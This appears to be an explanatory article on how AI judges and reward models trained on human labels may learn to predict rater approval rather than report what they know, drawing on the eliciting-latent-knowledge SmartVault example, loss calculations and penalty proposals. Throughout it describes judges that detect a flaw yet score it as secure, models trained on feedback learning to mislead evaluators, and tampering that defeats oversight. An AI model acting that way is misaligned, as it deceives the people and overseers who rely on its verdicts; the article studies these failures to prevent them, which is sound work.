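# AI judges that learn to predict human approval instead of reporting what they know

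## How an AI judge is trained on human labels, and two things it can learn

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use judges to evaluate single outputs, rank models, produce training data, and score outputs in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge may be an ordinary language model prompted to give a verdict, or a reward model, which outputs only a number. Developers commonly train reward models on the choices of raters, the people who compare outputs and mark the better one.

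Tasks that can be checked automatically don't need an AI judge. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against its tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions with software often have no such check, and that human review costs more as outputs grow longer. For these tasks, raters can label a limited set of examples, and an AI judge learns a standard from their labels and applies it to any number of new outputs without further human involvement. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting scores as proxies for what the developers intend.

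A judge's errors can pass to the model that trains on its verdicts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which fairly small language models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, and the model's accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

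### From a rater's choice to a score

Suppose a developer is building a coding assistant. One prompt is a request for a function that lets visitors download files only from the folder /data/reports. The assistant writes two responses. The first splits the requested path into folder names and compares them, one at a time, with the permitted folder. The second opens any file the visitor names. A rater notices that the second response has no check and chooses the first.

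A preference model is a judge that learns to predict choices like this one. Developers call it a reward model once they use its score in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual method from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ is

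$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The preference model has to supply the scores. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$. This is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the model. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_c$ that the rater chose and the response $y_r$ that the rater rejected. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can,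 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all the examples. If the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88 and incurs a loss of 0.13. Equal scores cost 0.69, and a gap of two points in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to every score would leave every probability as it was. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this pairwise loss as part of the standard recipe, with labels that come from human annotators, from a prompted language model or from both.

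Training on human labels fits the model to the behavior of raters. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which calls the reward model a "learned judge", explains that minimizing the loss matches the model's probabilities to the human win rates in the data. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one response, the ideal gap between the scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, which $\sigma$ turns back into 0.7. The formula has no term for whether the code works, so correctness affects the scores only through the raters' choices, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Where an answer key exists, developers can use the same loss to train for correctness instead, by marking the correct response as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still classes the result as a Bradley-Terry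 model.

Approval is the verdict a rater gives based on the evidence they have, whether or not that verdict is correct. For the function with no check at all, the rater's verdict is correct. The standard framework for cases where the verdict is wrong comes from a thought experiment about a diamond.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many sensors and actuators, because the best ways of operating them are too complicated for a person to follow. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show if the system carried out those actions. People watch predicted videos and evaluate what they see.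 A second model learns to predict their evaluations, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly. The second model is a judge in the sense used above, and the search procedure is an optimizer, a model or search process that looks for outputs the judge scores highly.

The search may find a plan that protects the diamond, one that swaps it for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The people watching would approve of any of these plans. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat those too.

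Their alternative is to get the information out of the predictor. The predictor correctly forecast the false picture from a complicated series of actions, and they argue that it could not have done so unless the tampering was reflected somewhere in its computation. This is latent knowledge, which a model represents and uses in its predictions but need not state. A developer could attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The developer can train the reporter only on scenes where people are sure of the answer. In the proposal, a weak AI operates the vault in these scenes, and any tampering it attempts is obvious.

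The three authors make precise what the reporter might learn from such scenes by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They grant that a real model would be messier, but argue that a sound training method should at least work in the simple case. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

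One possible reporter, which the paper calls the direct translator, searches the predictor's variables for where the diamond is and sets the human's variable to match. Another, called the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. In the paper's wording, the direct translator gives what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator gives what the human *would* believe after seeing the video and actions.

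On the training scenes, people are right about whether the diamond is there, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ once a stronger AI finds a way to tamper that no person could spot. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal.

### The same two possibilities in a judge

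*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of terms for language models trained on imperfect feedback in general, and a judge is a natural example. The judge's internal processing of a response corresponds to the predictor, its score to the reporter's answer, and the rater to the person watching the video. A judge is a direct translator if it answers by putting its own knowledge into human terms, and a human simulator if it answers by working out what a human would believe on seeing the same evidence.

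A rater can see every character of a program, unlike the human whose tampered camera hides the theft, but may still be unable to tell whether the program is correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give two examples of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one, a drone streams its laser sensor readings to a human operator. The operator can't interpret them and so doesn't know the shapes of nearby objects, while the machine may estimate those shapes well from the same data. In the other, a model trains on code that a human engineer has labeled correct or incorrect, then meets code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer. Even if every training label was right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label worked equally well in training, but they give different answers on the new code. Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator"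 for a model that predicts the label, since the evaluator may not be a person.

In the download function example, the coding assistant is now in reinforcement learning and acts as the optimizer, while the preference model scores its attempts. For the same prompt, it submits a short, tidy function that checks whether the requested path begins with "/data/reports". The function passes the tests that came with the task, but it also allows downloads of files it should protect, because the path of a neighboring folder, "/data/reports-private", begins with the same characters. A rater who read the code and saw the tests pass would miss this flaw and prefer the tidy function to the longer one that compares folder names.

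Three judges might score the two functions as follows. The numbers are invented, and the written verdicts are what each judge would output if it answered in words.

| Judge | Detects the flaw? | Verdict on the tidy function | Score, tidy function | Score, longer function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that misses the flaw | No | "Secure and concise" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct translator | Yes | "Insecure: also serves /data/reports-private" | −2.0 | 0.5 |
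| Human simulator | Yes | "Secure and concise" | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The logistic function converts a one-point lead into a 73% chance that the tidy function wins the comparison, and a 2.5-point deficit into an 8% chance. Training against the direct translator would steer the assistant away from the flawed function. Training against either of the other judges would teach the assistant to write more functions like it, and a developer who saw only the scores could not tell which of those two judges had produced them.

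### Detecting a flaw and reporting it

The judge that misses the flaw lacks a capability, and a model that understood file paths better could catch the flaw. The human simulator does detect the flaw, but its score doesn't depend on that detection because it is calculated to predict the human's label. People often describe this as the difference between being able to detect a problem and being willing to report it, though the simulator need not have any motive for withholding what it detected.

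It can be hard to tell whether a judge knows about a flaw. Christiano and colleagues count a model as giving a bad answer despite knowing better only if it understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. A code judge would fit this description if it predicted that a request for /data/reports-private/salaries.csv would return the file, but still rated the function as secure. However, asking about the private folder hints at the flaw, so the judge might work out the answer when asked without having represented the problem when it scored the function.

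Saunders, Yeh and colleagues measured something close to this difference before AI judges were common. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they trained language models at OpenAI on several tasks at once. One task was to decide whether an answer to a question contained a flaw, and another was to write a criticism that named a flaw. Because the same model did both, a gap between the tasks could not come from one model knowing more than another. The researchers found no clear trend of criticism catching up with detection as models grew, and they inferred that even large models may have relevant knowledge which they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". The gap alone does not show that a model is a human simulator, because the model may fail to name a flaw that is hard to put into words. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) applies the question to judges directly.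 When a judge's verdict is wrong, the model may lack the necessary information, or its internal state may contain the information without affecting the verdict. The paper calls the difference between what a judge represents and what its verdict exposes the "internal–output gap".

The example also separates three standards that are easy to confuse. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the model's own beliefs, meaning that it gives the value the model considers most probable. The third standard, approval, depends only on the rater's verdict. The judge that misses the flaw calls the tidy function secure, which is honest but false, and the rater approves. The direct translator's answer is honest and true, but the rater would mark it as a mistake. The human simulator's answer is neither honest nor true, and the rater approves it.

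A direct translator's honest answer can still be false. Suppose a judge wrongly represents the longer function as insecure, while the rater correctly considers it safe. A direct translator would report that the function is insecure, while a human simulator would give the rater's correct answer even though it contradicts the judge's own representation.

All of these standards give the same result on the first pair of responses, where one function had no check at all. The rater is right, the judge represents the same fact, and even a human simulator's answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. They call a policy honest only if all its answers are honest, and the human simulator fails that test because of its answers in other cases, such as the tidy function.

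Whether the judge's verdict on that function counts as dishonest depends on how we read the score. The judge misreports what it represents if we read the score as a rating of the function's security, but the same score is an accurate and honest forecast if we read it as a prediction of which function the rater would choose. The pairwise loss measures that prediction.

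## Why fitting human labels can favor predicting the rater

Paul Christiano argued in several posts in 2021 that training may favor the human simulator, before he and his co-authors published the SmartVault example. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) describes a model that takes in a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the answers used for training. Christiano calls the direct translator the "intended" model and the human simulator the "instrumental" model, though he also uses "instrumental" for any model that games its training loss. If both models predict that someone will blackmail Alice, the intended model reports the blackmail when asked, but the instrumental model leaves it out whenever the people writing the labels would have missed it.

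Christiano argues that a judge that reports what it knows and one that simulates the rater fit perfect labels equally well, but that the simulator fits better when the labels contain errors, because it predicts the errors too. Simulation may also be easier to learn for a model that already predicts people well.

### Labels without mistakes

When every label is right and the judge knows the right answer, a judge that predicts the rater and one that reports what it knows fit the labels equally well, like the two reporters on the SmartVault's training scenes. More correct labels would add the same amount to both losses, so they wouldn't separate the two. Which judge training produces then depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general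 readers, compares the choice to a coin flip.

Some machine learning researchers are more optimistic about generalization, meaning they expect a model trained to answer honestly where people can check to keep answering honestly where they can't. A code judge has to work out whether a function is secure anyway, so reporting the result seems like a simpler way to produce a correct label than also working out what a rater would think of the function. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, but they had no argument that training would actually produce an honest judge.

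*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment with a language model that has learned from English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers would train it to answer questions in English about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences, then ask it about their tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. Bilingual speakers could grade its answers about tone. Christiano doubted that training on two kinds of question would be enough. He suggested also rewarding answers about tone that sound plausible to someone who knows no French, which would leave only models that answer truthfully and models that make up convincing answers. Since the model already has to answer truthfully about grammar and meaning, answering every question truthfully might be the easiest thing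 to learn.

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. One commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, because a completely honest model, a coherent but often inaccurate one, and everything in between would all fit the training data. Christiano replied that an answer has to reflect much of what the words mean to people to stay coherent under every check a person might try. He thought this would rule out many of the dishonest alternatives.

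Even a positive result might not apply to judges. Pretraining text contains something close to honest answers about French sentences and far fewer convincing bluffs, so the model could have learned to answer honestly from that text. Christiano expected pretraining to stop helping in this way on tasks that no person can do, and he suggested repeating the test with a model that plays StarCraft and has read nothing about the game. A model judging code too subtle for any human reviewer would also have few honest human verdicts to learn from.

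Christiano didn't expect to see the simulator in models like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, but he thought it would eventually be a severe problem. Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make models honest in various settings where they state things they believe to be false. Further training on generic examples that discourage deception was among the best, which suggests that some honesty carries over from one setting to another. But in 2026 Anthropic, which collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, reported that models reverse their answers to please a user and contradict facts that they state correctly when asked neutrally. These contradictions show that models sometimes fail to report what they know, but a model could produce them without predicting a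 rater in detail.

### Mistakes that a judge can predict

Real labels contain mistakes, and their effect depends on whether the judge can predict them. Christiano gives the example of a person who glances at a room and counts the chairs but misses one hidden behind another object. If the judge also misses the hidden chair, the wrong label doesn't favor simulating the person over answering honestly. If the judge detects the chair and can infer why the person missed it, it can predict the wrong count, and training will penalize an honest answer.

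The size of that cost is easy to work out for a simple case. Take a set of comparisons in which one response is really better, and suppose that raters choose the worse one 4% of the time. Both judges know which response is better in every comparison. If a judge always gives the better response the same probability $p$ of winning, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.96\ln p - 0.04\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.96/p + 0.04/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.96$. The lowest loss is therefore

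$$L(0.96) = 0.96 \times 0.0408 + 0.04 \times 3.2189 = 0.0392 + 0.1288 = 0.168$$

nats per comparison, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. In terms of scores, the better response leads by $\ln(0.96/0.04)$, or about 3.2 points.

Suppose first that the errors are random: raters sometimes press the wrong button, and nothing in the prompt or the responses indicates when. The human simulator can predict that raters slip 4% of the time but not on which comparisons, so it can't do better than $p = 0.96$ either. Both judges have a loss of 0.168, so the labels again don't favor either one.

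Now suppose that all the errors fall on code like the tidy download function, with a flaw that raters always miss. The simulator can then predict every label correctly, including the 4% that favor the worse response. If it gives each predicted label a probability of 0.999, its loss is $-\ln 0.999$, or 0.001, and the loss approaches zero as its confidence rises. The direct translator goes by what it knows about the code, so it always predicts that the better response will win. Its best loss is still 0.168, which it reaches when it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence, 0.96, matches how often the label agrees with it. Greater confidence would increase its average loss. At $p = 0.999$, its loss would be 0.001 on most comparisons but 6.9 on each of the rater's mistakes, for an average of 0.277.

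Most sets of labels probably contain both predictable and random errors. If raters make predictable mistakes on 1% of comparisons and random ones on 3%, the simulator's loss is almost zero on the predictable 1%. On the other 99%, random errors occur at a rate of 3/99, so its average loss there is 0.136 nats per comparison. Its overall loss is therefore $0.99 \times 0.136 = 0.134$ nats per comparison.

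| Predictable errors | Random errors | Calibrated direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.168 | 0.134 |
| 4% | 0% | 0.168 | approaches 0 |

An intermediate judge might assign near certainty to the better response on ordinary code, but give both responses an even chance whenever it predicts that the rater will be fooled. With 4% predictable errors, its loss would be $0.04 \times 0.693 = 0.028$. That removes about five-sixths of the direct translator's penalty without ever scoring the worse response above the better one. But the judge must still predict the rater, and it can remove the rest of the penalty only by scoring the flawed code higher.

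Christiano warns that even a small advantage for the simulator will dominate in a large enough dataset. He uses a simplicity prior, under which each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its initial probability. Suppose this prior favored the direct translator by 9,000 bits. If 4% of the labels are wrong in predictable ways, the simulator gains 0.168 nats (0.242 bits) per comparison and catches up after about 37,000 comparisons. If 1% are predictably wrong and 3% are randomly wrong, it needs about 186,000, and if all the errors are random, it never catches up.

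Training a neural network doesn't literally work this way, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps and does not pick from a list of models ordered by length. Christiano approximates it as fitting the data with a penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values. This keeps the trade-off between fit and penalty, but it doesn't give the number of bits either judge would need, so the figures of 37,000 and 186,000 only illustrate how the advantage accumulates.

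Many rater errors probably follow patterns. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that people have cognitive and ethical biases whose effects depend on how a question is asked. A judge that sees the question's wording could learn such an effect. *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, traces the events that produce a label. One person puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and a second person sees it, classifies it and presses a button. The developers care about the strawberry, but the training data record the button press, so the most accurate predictor of the data has to take the second person into account. Researchers have since proved a theorem about learnable mistakes, and experiments that use a weaker model as the rater have measured how much stronger models copy its errors.

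Critics of this argument reply that labels don't have to be perfect to produce an honest model. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes a model by strengthening the computation that led to the answer. If most rewards go to honest answers, they may build a circuit that connects what the model knows to what it says, and a few wrong rewards won't necessarily replace that circuit with one that simulates the rater. The objection is strongest for algorithms in which rewards are rare and affect the model mainly through a learned estimate of future reward. A preference model is trained more directly on its labels, so every wrong label pushes its scores toward the rater's mistake through the loss. Even so, training might build the honest circuit first and stop before the mistakes have much effect.

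Christiano and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a training method with an inductive bias toward the direct translator would still find it if the labels contained few enough errors. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the method needs. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, the method could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 4%, the same 10,000 examples would contain 400 errors. They still treat label errors as the lesser problem because they see many promising ways to remove or tolerate them, but know of no reliable way to give training the right bias.

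### What counts as success for a preference model

A preference model succeeds at the task its loss sets when it predicts its raters, mistakes included. A question-answering model that predicts its labelers has failed at the task its developers had in mind, although Christiano and colleagues concede that when people supply the training labels, the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". That description applies to a preference model without the qualifier "in some sense".

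The simulator can have an advantage even when raters make no outright mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that any arbitrariness in human answers gives the simulator something extra to predict. Suppose two comparisons each pair a secure function with an insecure one. In the first, the flaw is obvious and 99% of raters choose the secure function. In the second, the insecure function is better documented and only 60% choose the secure one. A score that measured security alone would have the same gap both times, and its lowest possible average loss would be 0.51. A score that predicted the votes would have gaps of 4.6 and 0.4 points and a loss of 0.36. Raters in the second comparison may reasonably value good documentation, but the score that predicts their votes more accurately is a worse measure of security.

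Sometimes the developer wants a forecast of people's reactions. A commenter on *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* observed that nobody can predict the answer to "Is this good art?" without knowing about the person answering. A developer who wants a chatbot to write poems that readers enjoy can use a human simulator as the judge.

The score can mislead someone who reads it as evidence that code is secure or that a claim is true. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures used to find out, such as asking for their approval or going by what looks good to them in limited time. A preference model learns to predict the outcome of such a procedure. When raters miss the flaw, as with the tidy download function, no amount of further training on their choices would make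 that outcome good evidence of security.

This misreading becomes a practical problem when a model is optimized for human feedback. *Observation Interference* (2024) describes two results about assistants trained this way. Lang and colleagues proved that an assistant may learn to make its performance look better than it is when people see only part of the situation. Wen and colleagues found in experiments that optimizing for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. In both cases the feedback measured approval, but developers wanted to treat it as a measure of quality.

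### Reusing what a model knows about people

Christiano's other reason for expecting the human simulator applies even when the labels are perfect. Before a language model becomes a judge, it learns to predict huge amounts of human writing, including code reviews, complaints and arguments. This teaches it a lot about how people react to what they read. A human simulator can use that knowledge to predict a rater's verdict. A direct translator has to connect its own representation of a program, such as which files a request can reach, to what people mean by "secure".

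*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. The model's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, and both kinds of model need all of it. Translating this knowledge into natural language takes another 10,000 bits, while the simulator needs only 1,000 to find the part that predicts the labels. The totals are almost identical, but a simplicity prior would favor the simulator by a factor of $2^{9000}$, even if the labels had no errors.

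It is not obvious that only the simulator can economize. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, examines a simplified model that draws logical conclusions about the world and then uses them to answer a question. If $W$ is the world model and $f$ is the final step that produces the answer, the description length is

$$\text{length}(W) + \text{length}(f \mid W),$$

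leaving out the rules of deduction, which both versions share. The second term counts only the bits that $f$ needs once $W$ is available. For the simulator, $f$ looks up a conclusion of the form "the person answers *a* to question *q*" and repeats *a*. It can treat the question as a string of characters without interpreting it. For the direct translator, $f$ must turn the question into a statement about the world and turn the result back into words. That would ordinarily take many more bits. But a world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, and the direct translator could reuse that information too.

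According to the post, this very plausibly removes the simulator's advantage, except in two situations. The world model might represent people at the level of neurons, where there is no dictionary to read off. Or it might represent how people connect words to the world, along with their mistakes and biases. It would then be easiest for the direct translator to copy all of this, errors included, and it would end up answering like a simulator. The second case is more worrying for a judge built on a language model, since the model learned from human writing that mixes correct uses of "secure" with confident misuses.

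Another objection is that a model may have no distinct "model of the rater" to use. Its knowledge of people may be spread over millions of parameters, with no separate component for predicting them. Christiano made this point himself, in reply to a suggestion that a language model might reason its way to simulation because it had read that pleasing people is useful for almost any goal. He thought such reasoning was well beyond the models of the time. But simulation can also arise without the model deciding anything, because training strengthens whatever internal features help predict the labels, which are likely to include features that already help predict what people write. He added that this is simplest in supervised training, where the model outputs its prediction of a person's answer, as a language model already does. Preference models are trained in a similar way, directly on raters'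 recorded choices.

Christiano therefore expected simple forms of simulation to appear well before deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve some goal of its own. He was less sure how simulation compares with honest reporting, and thought the answer might depend on exactly what predicting the labels requires. Later that year, Christiano and colleagues relied less on reuse in their argument. They considered reuse almost inevitable when the predictor and reporter train together, but argued that a simulator could be simpler than a direct translator even if it had to learn about people from scratch, because translation may be so complex.

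### Withholding information about people

If knowledge of people makes them easy to simulate, developers could try to keep that knowledge out of the model. Christiano considers this approach in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (2021). A model with no knowledge of people would have no human predictor to reuse, and he agrees that this would fully answer the concern about reuse.

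He doubts that anyone could achieve it. Objects that people make carry information about which concepts come naturally to people, so a model that observes the world will learn something about how people think. The result might be a judge somewhere between a direct translator and a human simulator, which uses whatever it has learned about human thinking. The problem is even clearer for a judge that starts as a language model, because nearly all of its training text comes from people.

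Checking whether the information had stayed out would also be difficult. Developers could train a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first model's internal state, and then train the first model until the adversary fails. But according to a comment under the post, this test only works if the adversary doesn't already contain the facts, and an adversary with enough training may learn them on its own. Developers could limit its training or computing power, but then the first model might hold the information in a form too obscure for the adversary to find.

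Christiano also objects to making safety depend on a fixed set of secrets while the models predicting the labels grow more capable. He would prefer a method that works even when the model understands people and its own training well. But he says he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed, since it would at least break the particular arguments he had given for expecting simulation.

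The labels also carry information about the rater that developers can't remove. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano describes an idealized person who sees some observations, works out which states of the world could have produced them, and answers on that basis. A model that trains on enough of this person's answers can infer how the person pictures the world, even if it has no other information about people. It can then use its own knowledge to work out what the person would observe, and predict the person's answer from that.

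## Why a more capable judge may find simulation easier

A judge that had to learn about its raters from their labels alone would need to store what it learned, and the more complicated the raters' thinking, the more it would store. A direct translator must connect the judge's representations to the raters' terms, so the amount it stores also depends on the judge. Christiano and colleagues base their main argument on this difference. Raters change little from one generation of judges to the next, while the judges keep growing. Beyond some size, simulating the rater could become the simpler way to fit the labels, even if every label is correct.

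### What "more capable" can mean

A judge may be more capable because it knows more about what it judges. A better code judge might know how an operating system resolves unusual paths, or how two libraries behave when a program uses both. A direct translator then has more to report, but it must translate a larger and possibly stranger body of knowledge. A human simulator gains much less from this extra knowledge because it only needs what the rater would see, which for a code judge is mostly the code and the test results.

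A judge may instead be better at modeling raters. It might learn that reviewers rarely think about folder names that start the same way, or that they trust code with tidy comments. This knowledge makes a simulator more accurate and can let it learn to predict rater mistakes that had looked random. A direct translator has a narrower use for it, in working out what raters mean by "secure".

More computation for each verdict helps both kinds of judge. The translator can examine more of the judge's internal state, and the simulator can reason more thoroughly in the rater's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine one person who secretly tampers with the SmartVault's camera and then labels the video, and another who only watches it. The first person might exploit any of a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the watcher might not consider the right one. A reporter that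 copied the watcher's quick conclusion would then get the label wrong. With enough computation, a simulator could check all hundred, as a very patient person might, and get it right, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any person.

A larger model usually improves in all of these ways at once, but the argument that a more capable judge may find simulation easier depends mainly on its greater knowledge of the world.

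### Two costs that grow at different rates

Christiano and colleagues start from a case that favors honesty. To answer questions as a person would, a simulator needs the person's whole model of the world, a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and a way to extract what the person would see. A direct translator that only answers questions about diamonds needs a function that picks out diamonds in the judge's model. If the judge's model is small, the translator is probably simpler than the simulator.

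Symbols make it easier to see what happens as the judge grows. Let $s'$ be a state of the world as the judge represents it, and $s$ a state as the rater represents it. The direct translator applies a function $c$ and answers from

$$c(s').$$

The human simulator answers from

$$P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big).$$

Here $O'(s')$ is what the judge predicts the rater will see, $O(s)$ is what the rater would expect to see if $s$ were the case, and $P$ is the rater's beliefs. $P$ and $O$ describe the rater, so they stay the same as the judge grows. $O'$ belongs to the judge, but the SmartVault's predictor needs it anyway to forecast the video. The function $c$ has to draw on the rest of the judge's model, so it may get longer as that model gets larger or less familiar.

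To count the people in a room, a judge that represents the world as solid objects has to recognize a few shapes. A judge that represents molecules must first assemble them into objects, and atoms and fields would add further layers. A person counts the people in a video the same way however the judge represents the world. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how complicated it could become to translate a judge's representation into human terms, though they concede that this example can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

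They also work out a more precise case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The people in this imaginary world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. From changes in these counts, they have learned to recognize objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks individual cells. To say whether an object is present, the direct translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells and look for it, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator extracts the counts and reasons about objects, so its length and running time grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be both shorter and faster than the direct translator.

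Researchers call this kind of difference an ontology mismatch. A model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues think a real AI system might use abstractions that people lack, such as principles about how ideas spread that never mention what any individual believes. They don't expect it to think in terms of fundamental physics. They worry most about messy mismatches that people couldn't describe in terms of higher or lower levels. Such a mismatch might arise if a code judge predicted failures from thousands of overlapping patterns, none of which corresponded to a check that a reviewer would make.

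An example with invented numbers shows when translation might start to take more bits than simulation. Suppose that simulating the rater always takes 100,000 bits, and that translation takes 10,000 bits for a judge whose own model takes a million. The table compares three ways the bits needed for translation could grow as the judge's model gets larger.

| Size of the judge's model (bits) | Simulation | Translation, growing in proportion | Translation, growing with the square root | Translation, leveling off at 60,000 |
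|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 40,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 57,100 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 316,000 | 59,700 |

If the difficulty of translation grows in proportion to the size of the judge's model, translation becomes as hard as simulation when the model reaches 10 million bits. If it grows with the square root of the model's size, this happens at 100 million bits, and if it levels off below the difficulty of simulation, it never happens. The argument therefore requires translation to keep getting harder until it is harder than simulation. But a judge that learned ten times as many facts in familiar terms might need hardly any extra translation.

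### Penalizing the simulator

When both judges fit the labels equally well, developers could add a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ measures some property of the reporter and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty works if $R$ is larger for the simulator. In a preference model, the reporter corresponds to whatever turns the judge's knowledge into a score, which may be hard to separate from the rest of the network. Christiano and colleagues try five penalties, and for each they look for a counterexample, a possible situation in which training would still choose the simulator. They assume perfect labels. With learnable errors in the labels, the penalty would also have to outweigh the simulator's better fit.

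Penalizing complexity favors translation over simulation if translation is simpler. Developers already have methods that tend to do this, such as stopping training early or keeping the model's parameters small. They could also train a separate reporter for each narrow type of question, so that a translator would need only a few concepts while a simulator would still need a whole model of how a person thinks. But if the judge's model is large enough, translating even one concept may take more bits than describing how a person thinks, and the penalty would then favor the simulator.

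A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even a simple question, a simulator has to work through a person's understanding of the whole scene, while a translator may be able to look up something the judge has already computed. But looking things up can also be slow, because in a judge with $10^{13}$ variables, almost any answer might depend on very many of them. If the simulator could finish in a fixed time, translation would take longer than simulation in a large enough judge.

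Christiano and colleagues admit that human-style inference can't always be so quick. Recovering an encrypted message, for instance, would take an impractical amount of work. But the judge might also fail to solve a problem like that, and then the translator would have no answer to look up in the judge. Developers would need training questions that the judge has already solved and that a simulator could not answer quickly in some other way. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could build such a dataset, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

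### When belief is settled before the truth

Training could also penalize a judge for relying on what the predictor computes late. A simulator needs to know what the person will see, which the SmartVault's predictor computes last. Suppose a robber puts a false picture in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A simulator must wait until the predictor has also computed whether the picture rips much later in the video.

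Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring one attached to an early layer. The penalty would also have to include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could avoid it by reading only the original inputs and repeating the predictor's computation itself.

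A predictor can determine what a person will believe before it determines what is true. Christiano and colleagues describe a competent robber who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor can already determine that no viewer will think the diamond was stolen, even though it may not have determined whether the theft will happen.

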